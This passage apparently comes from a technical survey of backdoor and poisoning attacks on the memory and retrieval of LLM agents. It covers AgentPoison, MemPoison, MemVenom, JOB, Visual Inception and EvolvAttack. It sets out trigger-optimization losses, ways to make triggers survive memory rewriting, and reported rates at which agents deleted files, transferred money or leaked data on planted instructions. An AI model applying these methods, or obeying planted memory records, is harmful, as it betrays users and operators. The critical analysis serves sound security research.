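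| Without compactness | 63.0% / 54.0% | 38.6% / 47.0% | 82.0% / 59.0% |
| Without target loss | 81.3% / 55.1% | 57.1% / 45.9% | 90.2% / 83.6% |
| Without coherence | 83.5% / 57.7% | 67.7% / 52.8% | 95.4% / 70.5% |

Of the terms in the trigger optimization, uniqueness had the largest effect on retrieval. Removing it lowered retrieval success by 23 to 40 percentage points, while the compactness term contributed 17 to 27 points. Both results are consistent with the method's design, which maps queries containing the trigger to a distinct, compact region of the embedding space.

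The results suggest that benign accuracy depends more on uniqueness than on compactness, although Chen and colleagues write the opposite. Removing uniqueness lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for driving, 8.6 for question answering and 7.3 for health records, compared with 1.0, 2.9 and 0.4 points for removing compactness. This agrees with the earlier example of trigger C, whose tight cluster lay among the clean records.

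The coherence loss lowered the perplexity of triggered queries from 36.6 to 14.8 for the driving agent and from 955 to 505 for the health agent, but only from 81.8 to 76.6 for the question-answering agent. It reduced retrieval performance by at most about 3.5 points.

The target loss is the hardest to justify from these results. It is meant to make the agent choose the target action, and it raised that rate by 6.7 points for the driving agent but by less than 1.5 points for the other two. For the health agent, removing it raised end-to-end success from 58.3% to 83.6%. That agent already stated the target reasoning step in 96.7% of cases without the loss, so there was little room for improvement. End-to-end success also depends on whether the agent then writes a deletion command, which the loss doesn't measure. The loss may have ruled out triggers that would have worked better.

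However, the two health figures may not be comparable. With 100 test questions, every rate from a single run should be a whole percentage, but all four rates without the target loss, including benign accuracy, match whole numbers of questions out of 61 (83.6%, for example, is 51 out of 61). The complete method's 58.3% doesn't match any whole number out of 61, so the two versions may have been tested on different questions.

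Every trigger satisfies the published limit of 0.8 on the target loss. If the program used that value, the versions with and without the target loss were two runs of the same randomized search, and the difference between their results would not measure the effect of the loss.

### One planted record, one trigger token

AgentPoison states in its introduction that the attack works well with a single planted record and a one-token trigger. The experiments vary these separately. Average retrieval success was 62.0% with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger.

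The second result suggests that one well-chosen token can move a query far enough to retrieve the planted records, although this required more of them than any of the main tests. In a separate test on question answering, triggers of two, five and eight tokens all worked, and longer ones generally did better.

The first result conflicts with the strict rule, under which one planted record can succeed only when the agent retrieves a single record. Chen and colleagues say the driving agent retrieves several records and then has a language model choose the most relevant, which is one of their reasons for the strict rule. With k = 3, that rule would make the attack's success rate on this agent zero when only one record is planted.

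This experiment must therefore have retrieved only one record per query or counted any query that fetched the planted one as a success. The second reading matches the optimization goal, which is to retrieve at least one planted record. The 62.0% would then reflect a much easier standard than the 80.0% in the main driving test. If the health agent's 98.9% follows the strict rule, that agent can't have retrieved more than two records per query, because its store contained only two planted ones.

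### Re-tests on plain stores

Zhang and colleagues included AgentPoison in their 2025 benchmark of attacks on RAG. They kept its method for optimizing the trigger but replaced the planted examples with an instruction to answer "I don't know". With Contriever and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded on all 100 questions from HotpotQA, MS MARCO and SQuAD, and on 99% of those from Natural Questions. The search returned five texts, all of them planted.

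The retrieval result held up under the strict rule, with a different embedder and much larger stores. But it depended on the absence of competing texts. When Zhang and colleagues added the same five correct texts per question that had nearly stopped BadRAG and Phantom, AgentPoison succeeded on at most 5% of questions in any dataset. These texts repeat the original question, which a triggered query still contains, so they can evidently outrank a text built around the trigger.

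They also attacked a ReAct agent on StrategyQA with a store of 10,000 records, close to one of the original setups. This time only one answer, "I do not know", counted as success. They also reported how often the agent answered correctly, so the same runs can be scored by the looser rule, which counts every answer that isn't correct:

| Language model | Gave the attacker's answer | Gave any answer that wasn't correct |
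|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 54% |
| Hunyuan-Lite | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 63% |

The average is 39% by the strict rule and 61% by the loose one, which is fairly close to the 69% in the original paper. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the attack appears to succeed depends on the rule. The payload also differed from the original, which matters because a model that ignores an instruction in a retrieved record might still imitate a series of false examples. These results therefore show the effect of the scoring more clearly than how well the original payload would work on each model.

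The benchmark also tested AgentPoison in conversations of several turns, where a language model rewrote the user's last message before the search. None of the planted texts reached the prompt, but the attack's measured success still ranged from 29% to 72% across seven language models because the models often said they didn't know.

Wang and colleagues tested an adapted AgentPoison on three agents with plain stores, again with one planted record and k = 1. The planted record ranked first for 83%, 59% and 43% of triggered queries, and end-to-end success was 72%, 51% and 43%. Benign accuracy fell by one to three points. These retrieval rates are well below those in the original health test, but their range includes the 62.0% that Chen and colleagues reported for a single record. The attack did far worse on memories that rewrite what they store.

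*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) identifies a different problem in some other reproductions, which measured retrieval with plain queries and left out the trigger the attack depends on. In Gowda's own test, at least one planted record appeared in the results for 25% of plain queries and 100% of triggered ones. Gowda treats the lower figure as an evaluation mistake, but it also measures stealth, and planted records that appear this often without the trigger are not well hidden. In a separate test, a tool-using agent based on GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action in 48% of cases. Gowda did this work in the Berkeley laboratory of Dawn Song, a co-author of AgentPoison, so it isn't a fully independent check.

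The most recent re-test uses newer, though small, language models. In October 2026, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, attacked EHRAgent and the ReAct agent as a starting point for testing a defence. They used the Dense Passage Retriever and two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III. Without a defence, the results were:

| Language model | Data | Retrieval | Target action | End to end | Benign accuracy |
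|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | eICU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | MIMIC-III | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | StrategyQA | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | eICU | 100% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MIMIC-III | 100% | 81.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | StrategyQA | 47.1% | 96.4% | 80.0% | 28.0% |

For health records, the attack still worked on language models released long after the original paper, but the exact rates are less certain. For Claude Haiku 4.5, all the eICU figures are multiples of 1/24 and all the MIMIC-III figures are multiples of 1/16, which suggests a few dozen test questions at most.

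The benign accuracies are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned agent. On StrategyQA, the agents were right less than 30% of the time when the trigger was absent from the query, although guessing yes or no would give about 50%. Either the planted records disrupted normal queries, in which case the attack was not stealthy, or the agents already performed badly before the poisoning.

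The StrategyQA results also have the original scoring problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of the defences, the agent retrieved only planted records for 3.1% of triggered queries and took the target action in 0.5% of cases, but the attack's end-to-end success was 65.5%. That supposed success rate equals the agent's error rate on ordinary questions, since benign accuracy in that test was 34.5%. The same is true of a second defence, with 62.0% end-to-end success and 38.0% benign accuracy.

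## MemPoison: triggers for memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison's trigger works only if the planted record preserves it exactly. A plain store saves text as it arrives, so the trigger survives, but a selective memory uses a language model to rewrite text before storing it. MemPoison, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is a retrieval backdoor designed to survive this rewriting. They also measured how much the rewriting weakens earlier attacks.

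### How a selective memory stores a fact

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that works in two steps. After each exchange, a language model receives the user's message, the assistant's reply, a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and lists the facts worth keeping. The system then fetches the ten stored memories most similar to each fact, and the model compares them with the fact and either adds it, merges it into an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing.

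LangMem, a memory library for the agent framework LangChain, also has a language model extract facts and compare them with existing memories. In an example from LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, a user says "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" and the system stores "User prefers dark mode for all applications", which keeps the meaning but changes several of the words.

A-Mem (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A-MEM*) rewrites less because it keeps the original text of each interaction in a note. A language model adds keywords, tags and a short description, and the system embeds all of this text together. It also links the note to similar ones and may revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes.

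### Three ways to lose a trigger

Suppose someone tells an agent: "Copper lantern seven, I take the early train on Fridays." The first three words stand for a trigger and the rest for a payload, although this one is harmless. A selective memory can separate or alter them in three ways:

| What happens to the trigger | What the memory stores | What a triggered query finds |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops it as noise | "User takes the early train on Fridays." | No record with the trigger |
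| The model stores it separately | "User mentioned a copper lantern." and "User takes the early train on Fridays." | The lantern record, without the payload |
| The model rewords it | "User, who owns seven copper lanterns, takes the early train on Fridays." | A weaker match, which other records may outrank |

Rewording a trigger can weaken it even when all the words remain in some form, because the attacker chose a particular sequence of tokens for its effect on the embedding, and a paraphrase may not have that effect.

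Wang and colleagues also planted payloads without a trigger. The selective memories stored these in at least 87% of attempts, but the planted record never ranked first for a test query. Storing a false fact was therefore easy, and the difficulty was keeping it attached to something that would retrieve it.

### AgentPoison after rewriting

The table adds three selective memories to AgentPoison's earlier results on the plain store. It lists results for a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, in that order. Each agent had 2,000 clean records, one planted record and 100 test questions. An attempt counts as stored if both the trigger and the payload reached the memory.

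| Memory | Stored | Planted record ranked first | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store | 100 / 100 / 100% | 83 / 59 / 43% | 72 / 51 / 43% |
| A-Mem | 87 / 12 / 32% | 54 / 10 / 11% | 31 / 8 / 6% |
| LangMem | 63 / 79 / 46% | 2 / 0 / 0% | 2 / 0 / 0% |
| Mem0 | 57 / 7 / 1% | 3 / 0 / 0% | 2 / 0 / 0% |

LangMem stored both parts in about half to four fifths of attempts, but triggered queries almost never retrieved the planted record. If the two parts had stayed together and unchanged, retrieval should have worked about as well as in the plain store, so LangMem must have split most pairs across separate records or altered them.

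The A-Mem figures are harder to explain. As published, A-Mem keeps the original text of every interaction, so both parts should nearly always survive. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) benchmarked five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that malicious instructions reached the store in about 61% of runs for Mem0 and nearly all runs for the other four, including A-Mem. They used plain-language instructions without a trigger and counted an instruction as stored even if only a fragment survived, which is an easier standard. Even so, the 12% and 32% storage rates that Wang and colleagues report for A-Mem suggest that they added an extraction step or configured the system differently.

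The comparison also comes from the paper on MemPoison, a rival attack, which had to adapt AgentPoison for the test. The adapted version joins the trigger and the payload, which AgentPoison keeps separate as key and value, into one text and delivers it through conversation. An attacker with the write access that AgentPoison assumes could insert the record after the extraction step and avoid the initial rewriting.

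A poor adaptation is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, though, because even MemPoison's own trigger, which is optimized for selective memory, does poorly there if nothing in the sentence connects it to the payload. When Wang and colleagues attached that trigger to the payload without such a connection, the attack succeeded in 48% to 91% of cases on the plain store, 10% to 18% on A-Mem and none on LangMem or Mem0.

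Dong and colleagues' attack, designed for delivery through conversation, did only slightly better, succeeding in 11% to 26% of cases on A-Mem and at most 14% on the other two. It depends on a chain of reasoning steps, which the extractor can shorten or break up. The rewriting also reduced the attack's side effects. For the personal assistant, benign accuracy under attack was 92% with Mem0, twice that with the plain store.

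### A trigger that belongs to the sentence

MemPoison has three parts, each meant to prevent a different way the attack could fail. Wang and colleagues call one of them a semantic relational bridge, a sentence in which the payload depends on the trigger. In the harmless example, the attacker could replace the lantern phrase with an invented town and say, "When I stay in Corvane, I take the early train on Fridays." An extractor that drops the town changes the fact, and one that splits the sentence leaves two fragments that make little sense alone, so a competent summarizer will tend to keep the trigger and payload together.

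The trigger also has to resemble a name. Language models reword ordinary phrases freely, but they usually copy names of people, places and organizations exactly, because a changed name refers to something else. Wang and colleagues optimize the trigger's tokens so that a named-entity recognizer, a small model that finds names in text, labels them as a name.

The remaining part places the records in the embedding space, with the same aims as AgentPoison's compactness and uniqueness losses. A concentration loss draws texts containing the trigger into a tight cluster. An isolation loss keeps that cluster away from clean records:

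L_iso = (1 / (B·N)) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − cₙ‖)

Here T(τ, sᵢ) is the bridge sentence that joins trigger τ to text sᵢ, E is the embedder, and c₁ to c_N are the centres of clusters of clean records. B is the number of sample texts, and the constant δ is a safety margin. Only centres closer than δ add to the loss, each by the amount its distance falls short of δ.

AgentPoison's uniqueness loss has no such limit, so in the earlier two-dimensional example it scored trigger B worse than a trigger that landed on the clean records at (3, 20). With a margin of 5, the isolation loss is zero for B and 1.67 for the other trigger, so B scores better.

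The margin δ has to suit the embedder. If δ is larger than every distance, no term reaches zero, and the loss becomes δ minus the average distance. That is the same as AgentPoison's uniqueness loss, apart from the constant δ and the texts being embedded. Averaging over the centres also weakens the penalty when there are many clusters. With 100 clusters, an embedding that lands exactly on one centre and is at least δ from the rest adds only δ/100 to the loss, and a small gain in concentration could outweigh that.

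The two methods also search for triggers differently. MemPoison starts with a plausible name suggested by GPT-4 and changes it one position at a time. At each position, it uses gradients to find tokens that look like part of a name, rather than tokens that improve retrieval. It then tries each candidate in the trigger, computes the concentration and isolation losses, and keeps the best one. It repeats this process with new samples.

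MemPoison computes the retrieval losses directly for each candidate, so it avoids the error in HotFlip's estimates for that part of the search. It also needs only the embedder's outputs at that stage, and takes its gradients from the name recognizer. In principle, an attacker could therefore optimize against an embedder available only as a paid service, though Wang and colleagues use a surrogate embedder that they run themselves. MemPoison has no counterpart to AgentPoison's target loss, so the search doesn't involve the agent's language model.

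### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time, evidently on Mem0, because the complete version's benign and attack rates match their Mem0 results. Each pair gives the share of triggered queries for which the planted record ranked first, then the end-to-end success rate.

| Version | Personal | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 98% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 95% / 91% |
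| Without the bridge | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Without the name loss | 72% / 68% | 40% / 36% | 65% / 62% |
| Without concentration | 56% / 54% | 30% / 30% | 24% / 21% |
| Without isolation | 78% / 75% | 63% / 62% | 33% / 32% |

The attack needs the bridge on Mem0. With the bridge but no name loss, the memory still stored both parts in 82% to 92% of attempts, but retrieval was much worse, which is consistent with the extractor keeping the trigger but changing its wording. This version is also the best available guide to how AgentPoison would do with its trigger wrapped in a suitable sentence. AgentPoison would probably have done far better that way than its 0% to 2% in the main comparison, though still well below MemPoison.

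Removing concentration hurt MemPoison more than removing isolation did, whereas removing uniqueness hurt AgentPoison's retrieval most. The number of planted records may explain the difference. MemPoison's single record has to be close to every triggered query, while AgentPoison's main tests planted 2 to 20 records, any of which could be near a given query.

The evidence that isolation protects normal use is weaker. Removing isolation from the complete method lowered benign accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but removing the name loss also lowered it by 2 to 5 points. With 100 test questions per agent, chance could account for much of the difference. Counting how many normal queries retrieved the planted record would have been a more direct test.

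### Success on all three memories

MemPoison worked on every selective memory tested. The results are again in the order personal, medical and financial. The last column gives accuracy on the same memory without an attack.

| Memory | Stored | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy, attacked | Benign accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100 / 98 / 100% | 89 / 90 / 90% | 87 / 89 / 88% | 91 / 87 / 87% |
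| LangMem | 91 / 100 / 99% | 83 / 77 / 79% | 94 / 84 / 87% | 94 / 86 / 86% |
| Mem0 | 98 / 94 / 97% | 95 / 94 / 91% | 96 / 96 / 89% | 93 / 94 / 91% |

These figures again come from one planted record, delivered in a single conversational turn, and a trigger optimized only on the personal assistant's data. On Mem0, almost every stored record was also retrieved, so the few failures mostly happened before or after the search. LangMem was the hardest target. It stored every planted record for the medical agent, but the planted record ranked first for only 79% of triggered queries.

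MemPoison's triggers worked best at three tokens. A single token almost always reached the memory but influenced the embedding too little to control retrieval. With four or five, the extractor more often shortened or paraphrased the name, so storage, retrieval and end-to-end success all fell. AgentPoison doesn't have this tradeoff between surviving extraction and controlling retrieval. The kind of name mattered much less than its length, and triggers resembling places, people or organizations all did better than phrases that didn't look like names.

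A selective memory also keeps changing after it stores a record. Wang and colleagues planted records and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory consolidated its records, updated them or forgot some:

| Operation | Attack success, 10 rounds | Attack success, 40 rounds | Benign accuracy, 10 rounds | Benign accuracy, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
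| Updating | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

Consolidation damaged the genuine memories more than the planted one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to summaries that merge details or invent facts, but they report no attack-free run for comparison. The planted record's distance from all the others helps it survive. Mem0, for example, considers changing a memory only if it is among those most similar to a new fact, and few ordinary facts resemble such an isolated record. Forty rounds is still a short period of use for a personal assistant, and if a user later contradicted the planted claim directly, the system might well delete it.

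The tests don't show how an attacker would reach someone else's memory. MemPoison plants its record through conversation with the agent, but memory systems often keep each user's memories separate. LangMem's memory manager, for instance, stores memories under a user's identifier by default, so an attacker with a separate account would poison only their own memory. The attack requires a shared memory, access to the victim's account, or some way to get the sentence into the victim's conversation. The victim's later query must also contain the invented name.

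### The Hermes Agent test

Wang and colleagues assembled the agents used in most of these experiments, but they also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant with long-term memory from Nous Research. They used the ordinary chat interface to present a harmful medical recommendation containing the trigger as the user's personal preference. They then opened a new session and asked medical questions that included the trigger.

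| Language model in Hermes | Stored | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had done much worse in an earlier test, where the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In that test, a separate component decided what to store and the model only answered questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training protects a model better when it decides what to remember than when it uses stored memories.

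The figures support part of this. In the earlier test, 92% of attempts reached the memory and 88% succeeded, so Claude acted on nearly all of the stored records. At that rate, the 20% storage rate in Hermes would have led to a success rate of about 19%, so lower storage accounts for most of the drop from 88% to 12%. But Claude acted on only about 60% of the records it stored in Hermes, so it also seems to have resisted more when reading them.

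The two tests differed in other ways. The earlier one apparently used the personal assistant, while the Hermes payload was medical advice, which warrants more scrutiny. A test would also count as a failure to store whether Claude recognized an attack, thought the remark not worth saving, or saved the preference without the odd name.

It is also unclear whether the Hermes test measured retrieval. According to Nous Research's documentation page *Persistent Memory*, Hermes's built-in memory consists of two small text files. Hermes loads both in full into the prompt at the start of each session, with no similarity search, so the planted record is there whether or not a query contains the trigger. The embedding losses therefore have no effect, and success depends only on whether the model stores the statement and later applies it.

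Hermes can also use outside memory services such as Mem0, but Wang and colleagues don't specify which memory they used. If it was the built-in one, the test shows a persistent false instruction, not a retrieval backdoor. The agent's answers to medical questions without the trigger would then be important, but they report no benign accuracy for Hermes.

### Do models resist better when they write?

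No later work re-runs MemPoison's triggers, but several studies test whether models are more careful about storing memories than about using them. These studies mostly use false facts and instructions in plain language.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that a user asks an assistant to read, to make it remember something false about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in only 15 of 200 cases in which the memory was meant to influence later actions, which agrees with the Hermes result for Claude. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are also recent, safety-trained models, stored false memories at rates above 97% and 99%, respectively. Resistance to storing false memories therefore seems to be specific to particular models rather than a general result of safety training.

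*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested Hermes itself with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On average across six kinds of attack, Hermes stored the malicious content 67% of the time, and stored content influenced a later session 65% of the time. For OpenClaw, another open-source agent, the figures were 34% and 17%. Both agents used the same language model, so the differences come from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, while OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to see old memories.

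The most direct evidence against Wang and colleagues' interpretation comes from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 310 attack scenarios on 24 combinations of agent, memory and language model. None of the models was a Claude model. On average, malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the agent later recalled it in 76.1%, adopted it in 53.7% and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recalling the content and adopting it, so these models resisted malicious content more when using memories than when storing them.

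The same benchmark allows a comparison between each agent's native memory and Mem0. The table shows how often the malicious content persisted:

| Agent | Language model | Native memory | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| Hermes | MiniMax-M3 | 59.4% | 87.1% |
| Hermes | GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax-M3 | 75.8% | 66.8% |
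| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 69.0% |

On Hermes, switching to Mem0 made it easier to plant content with every language model, but on OpenClaw the switch made it harder. Wang and colleagues' account would predict the Hermes result if the agent's own model had been acting as a filter. The effect of moving storage to another component therefore depends on the agent, and one comparison with Claude can't establish a general rule.

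Whether an agent stores the content probably also depends on how suspicious it looks when it arrives. Gao and colleagues (2026), whose unrelated benchmark is also called *MemPoison*, distinguish content that is plainly malicious when stored from content that becomes harmful only in a later context or in combination with other memories. They argue that a filter at the writing stage can catch the first kind, but can stop the second only by also rejecting useful information. The Hermes payload was a harmful medical recommendation, which a cautious model could reject as harmful. Claude might have stored a more innocent-looking preference much more often.

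## Images as triggers for agents that read screens

A web agent carries out tasks in a browser by looking at a page, usually as a screenshot, and deciding what to click or type. If it also searches its memory with that screenshot, a mark on the page can work like a trigger phrase, and the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. *MemVenom*, published in June 2026, is an attack of this kind.

### How a screenshot becomes a query

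The search uses an image encoder, which embeds pictures. Some encoders, such as CLIP, place text and images in the same embedding space, so a written question can also retrieve a picture. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes assistants that embed each turn of a conversation together with its image and later show the retrieved image to the model as a record of what happened.

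At each step of a task, a web agent in *MemVenom* takes a screenshot, embeds it and fetches the most similar items from memory. A vision-language model then receives the user's goal, the screenshot and the retrieved items, and picks the next action. Each item may hold text, an image or both. The memory also links related items, so a search that finds one item can also return the items linked to it.

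These links help the attacker much as the separate keys and values do in AgentPoison. A planted screenshot triggers retrieval, while the payload is in linked items that don't have to resemble any query. One item states the attacker's task in plain text, and another is an image meant to make the model prioritize its memory over the user's request. The attacker can switch tasks by replacing only the text.

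### MemVenom's objective

The attacker collects N ordinary screenshots, and a program pastes a candidate trigger τ into the same region of each. Let C(τ) be the mean embedding of the triggered screenshots and C_raw the mean embedding of the originals. The search then solves:

minimize over τ in Ω: L_cmp(τ) − λ_sep · d(C(τ), C_raw) + λ_reg · L_reg(τ) + λ_space · L_space(τ)

Here d is a distance between embeddings, and the λs are weights. L_cmp is the average distance of the triggered screenshots from their mean, as in AgentPoison's compactness loss. L_space is the negative of the average distance between the triggered screenshots and the items already in memory. It closely resembles AgentPoison's uniqueness loss and shares its weakness of relying on an average.

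MemVenom adds the term with C_raw to move triggered screenshots away from the same pages without the mark, because a web agent's memory may hold items that look little like the pages it visits next. The term is less necessary in AgentPoison, where the clean keys are themselves old queries.

Ω is the set of allowed triggers, which limits their place and size, and L_reg constrains their appearance. Without such limits, a trigger covering the whole page would form the tightest cluster. Every triggered screenshot would then be identical and L_cmp would be zero, but the agent could not read the page. Under these limits, a small trigger has to affect the embedding more than everything else on the screen does.

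Once the trigger is ready, the attacker plants the triggered screenshot closest to the cluster's centre. This screenshot is guaranteed to rank first under a weaker condition than an arbitrary one would need. Suppose all triggered screenshots lie within r of the centre, the planted one lies ε from the centre, and every clean record lies at least D from the centre. A triggered query is then at most r + ε from the planted screenshot and at least D − r from any clean record, so the planted one ranks first if D > 2r + ε. With an arbitrary member of the cluster, as in AgentPoison, the guarantee requires D > 3r. If r is 2 and D is 5, an arbitrary screenshot might not rank first, but one 0.5 from the centre will.

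### What changes when the trigger is an image

The isolated cluster of embeddings carries over from text almost unchanged, but image triggers are easier to find. Pixels, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient accurately predicts the effect of such changes, so an attacker can repeatedly adjust the whole trigger at once. But the trigger has to keep working after the browser scales the page and the encoder shrinks the screenshot.

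Someone who controls a page can show the trigger to an agent directly, whereas AgentPoison's attacker needs some way to get an odd phrase into another person's query. A site's owner could show the visual trigger to every visiting agent and remove it afterwards, and an advertiser might be able to do the same inside an advert. The trigger would still have to appear in the region used during optimization, and scrolling or a different window size could move it.

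MemVenom's threat model lets the attacker only add records to memory, and doesn't explain how the mark gets onto the page. The test tasks ran on public sites, including airline and shopping pages, so the researchers presumably added the mark to the screenshots themselves. They call the attack black-box, which is true of the vision-language model, but the trigger search uses the retrieval module's image encoder and the embeddings of existing memory items. A real attacker might need substitutes for these.

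### Success on three web agents

The experiments used SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and a ReAct-style web agent, all with the same memory system. The user's tasks came from SeeAct's published set, which covers ten website categories. The attacker's tasks were to open a decoy page, transfer money, leak private data or delete a file. Each agent was tested with three Qwen3-VL models and with GPT-5.4.

Retrieval succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases in 47 of the 48 combinations. In the remaining one, which used GPT-5.4, it succeeded in only 54%. The vision-language model isn't involved in the search, so the drop probably came from the pages the agent happened to visit or from a fault in the run.

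End-to-end success varied far more. In the table, each pair gives the average over the four models and then the result for GPT-5.4 alone.

| Attacker's task | SeeAct | LiteWebAgent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a decoy page | 77 / 80% | 81 / 92% | 85 / 99% |
| Transfer money | 78 / 29% | 58 / 75% | 55 / 35% |
| Leak private data | 89 / 93% | 61 / 94% | 54 / 23% |
| Delete a file | 88 / 88% | 56 / 94% | 77 / 92% |

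The abstract's figure of "up to 99.15%" is the highest of these 48 results, and the average is 72%. Larger models were not safer, since the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 65% and the other three averaged about 74%. SeeAct had the highest average of the three agents, although its prompt includes instructions not to make final submissions and to stop if a task requires potentially harmful actions.

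The researchers calculate the end-to-end figures by multiplying a retrieval rate by an action rate, which they seem to have measured separately. They define the action rate as how often the agent does what the attacker wants after successful retrieval. But in a version without the planted screenshot, the action rate was still 94% even though retrieval was 0%, so they presumably measured it by putting the payload directly into the prompt. If so, the end-to-end rates are estimates that assume the two steps are independent.

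All the harmful actions took place on local test pages, some with addresses containing words such as "fake_bank". These signs that nothing real was at stake may have made a model less careful than it would be with a customer's actual account.

### How much the payload image adds

The researchers write an instruction in faint text on the image that promotes the memory. The model can read this text, but a person may overlook it. They also use surrogate encoders to change the image's pixels slightly, which moves its embedding closer to the instruction's. For SeeAct with the 8-billion-parameter model and the decoy-page task, plain text alone gave an end-to-end success rate of 74%. Faint text raised this to 85%, and the pixel changes raised it to 94%.

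Plain text therefore accounts for most of the effect. In the published examples, this text is an open command to leave the user's task, so anyone who read the stored records would notice it. The increases are also uncertain, because the action rates behind the 74% and 85% match 13 and 15 out of 17 tasks, a difference of two tasks.

A comparison with AgentPoison, adapted to screenshots, also suggests that the payload matters more than the details of the trigger objective. Across two agents and two models, the adapted attack retrieved planted records in 90% to 98% of cases, about as often as MemVenom. Its end-to-end success was 12 to 20 points lower than MemVenom's with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 2 to 4 points lower with the larger Qwen3-VL-PLUS. An adapted corpus poisoning attack retrieved its records in 47% to 69% of cases.

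The evidence on normal performance is thin. The benign accuracies correspond to whole numbers out of 17 tasks, and the agents failed most of them even with a clean memory. Across the 12 comparisons, the agents succeeded in 56 of 204 runs before poisoning and 62 after it. The clean ReAct agent's score ranged from 5 to 8 out of 17, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss. Plots of retrieval without the trigger are more convincing, showing that planted items rarely reach the prompt, whatever the value of k, whereas adapted corpus poisoning also affects pages without the trigger.

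### Text queries that fetch planted images

Text triggers can also work on stores of images. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes JOB, an attack on image generators that retrieve existing pictures as guides (retrieval-augmented diffusion models). The attacker plants four pictures of a target, such as a volcano, in a store of 50,000. A program then learns a five-word trigger by sampling words and rewarding those that retrieve the planted pictures and lead the generator to draw the target. The program needs no gradients from the retriever.

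In a test with 20 target captions and two versions of a generator, JOB retrieved planted pictures for 74% and 78% of triggered queries, and the generated image matched the target in 53% and 57% of cases. Benign accuracy fell by less than three points. BadRDM, which trains the retriever itself, reached 70% for retrieval but only 38% and 40% for generation, and lowered benign accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The published JOB triggers tend to describe the target's appearance, so some matches may result more from the trigger's wording than from the planted pictures. Running the same queries on a clean store would separate the two effects.

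A topic can also serve as the trigger, as it does in BadRAG. Qian (2026), in *Visual Inception*, attacks a shopping assistant that remembers users' photos. The attacker makes barely visible changes to a photo so that its embedding moves towards a product category, and later requests in that category retrieve it. For a target query Q, the retrieval loss is:

L = −log [ exp(cos(E(I), E(Q))/α) / Σₘ exp(cos(E(m), E(Q))/α) ]

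I is the altered photo, E is the encoder, m runs over the records in memory and α is a temperature. Qian's loss compares many records for one query, whereas BadRAG's compares one passage's similarity across many queries, so Qian's accounts for competition between records that BadRAG's leaves out. But nothing in Qian's loss penalizes retrieval by unrelated queries. Those queries are protected only because the photo's embedding is close to the chosen category.

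The assistant recommended what the attacker wanted in 85.1% of cases. Qian also tested the assistant without the planted photo, a control that the original AgentPoison experiments lacked, and attributed a rate of 82.3% to the photo. The attributed rate fell to 61.2% when only 30% of the later queries overlapped with those used in the optimization.

### EvolvAttack: memory as a second condition

*EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor in the vision-language model itself. TrojanRAG also alters a model's weights, but it trains the embedder so that the trigger controls retrieval. In EvolvAttack, the trigger is a small blue square on the screenshot, which does not directly affect what the search returns. The model acts on the square only when the retrieved memory already contains the payload, so a tester who shows the square to an agent with an empty memory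 will see normal behaviour.

The attack teaches this rule with four losses. Each one rewards the model for a particular output, given a screenshot and some simulated memory:

| Loss | Blue square | Retrieved memory | Output to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | Empty or harmless | Normal action |
| Dormant | Yes | Harmless | Normal action, occasionally the payload |
| Backdoor | Yes | Contains the payload | Payload |
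| Gate | No | Contains the payload | Normal action |

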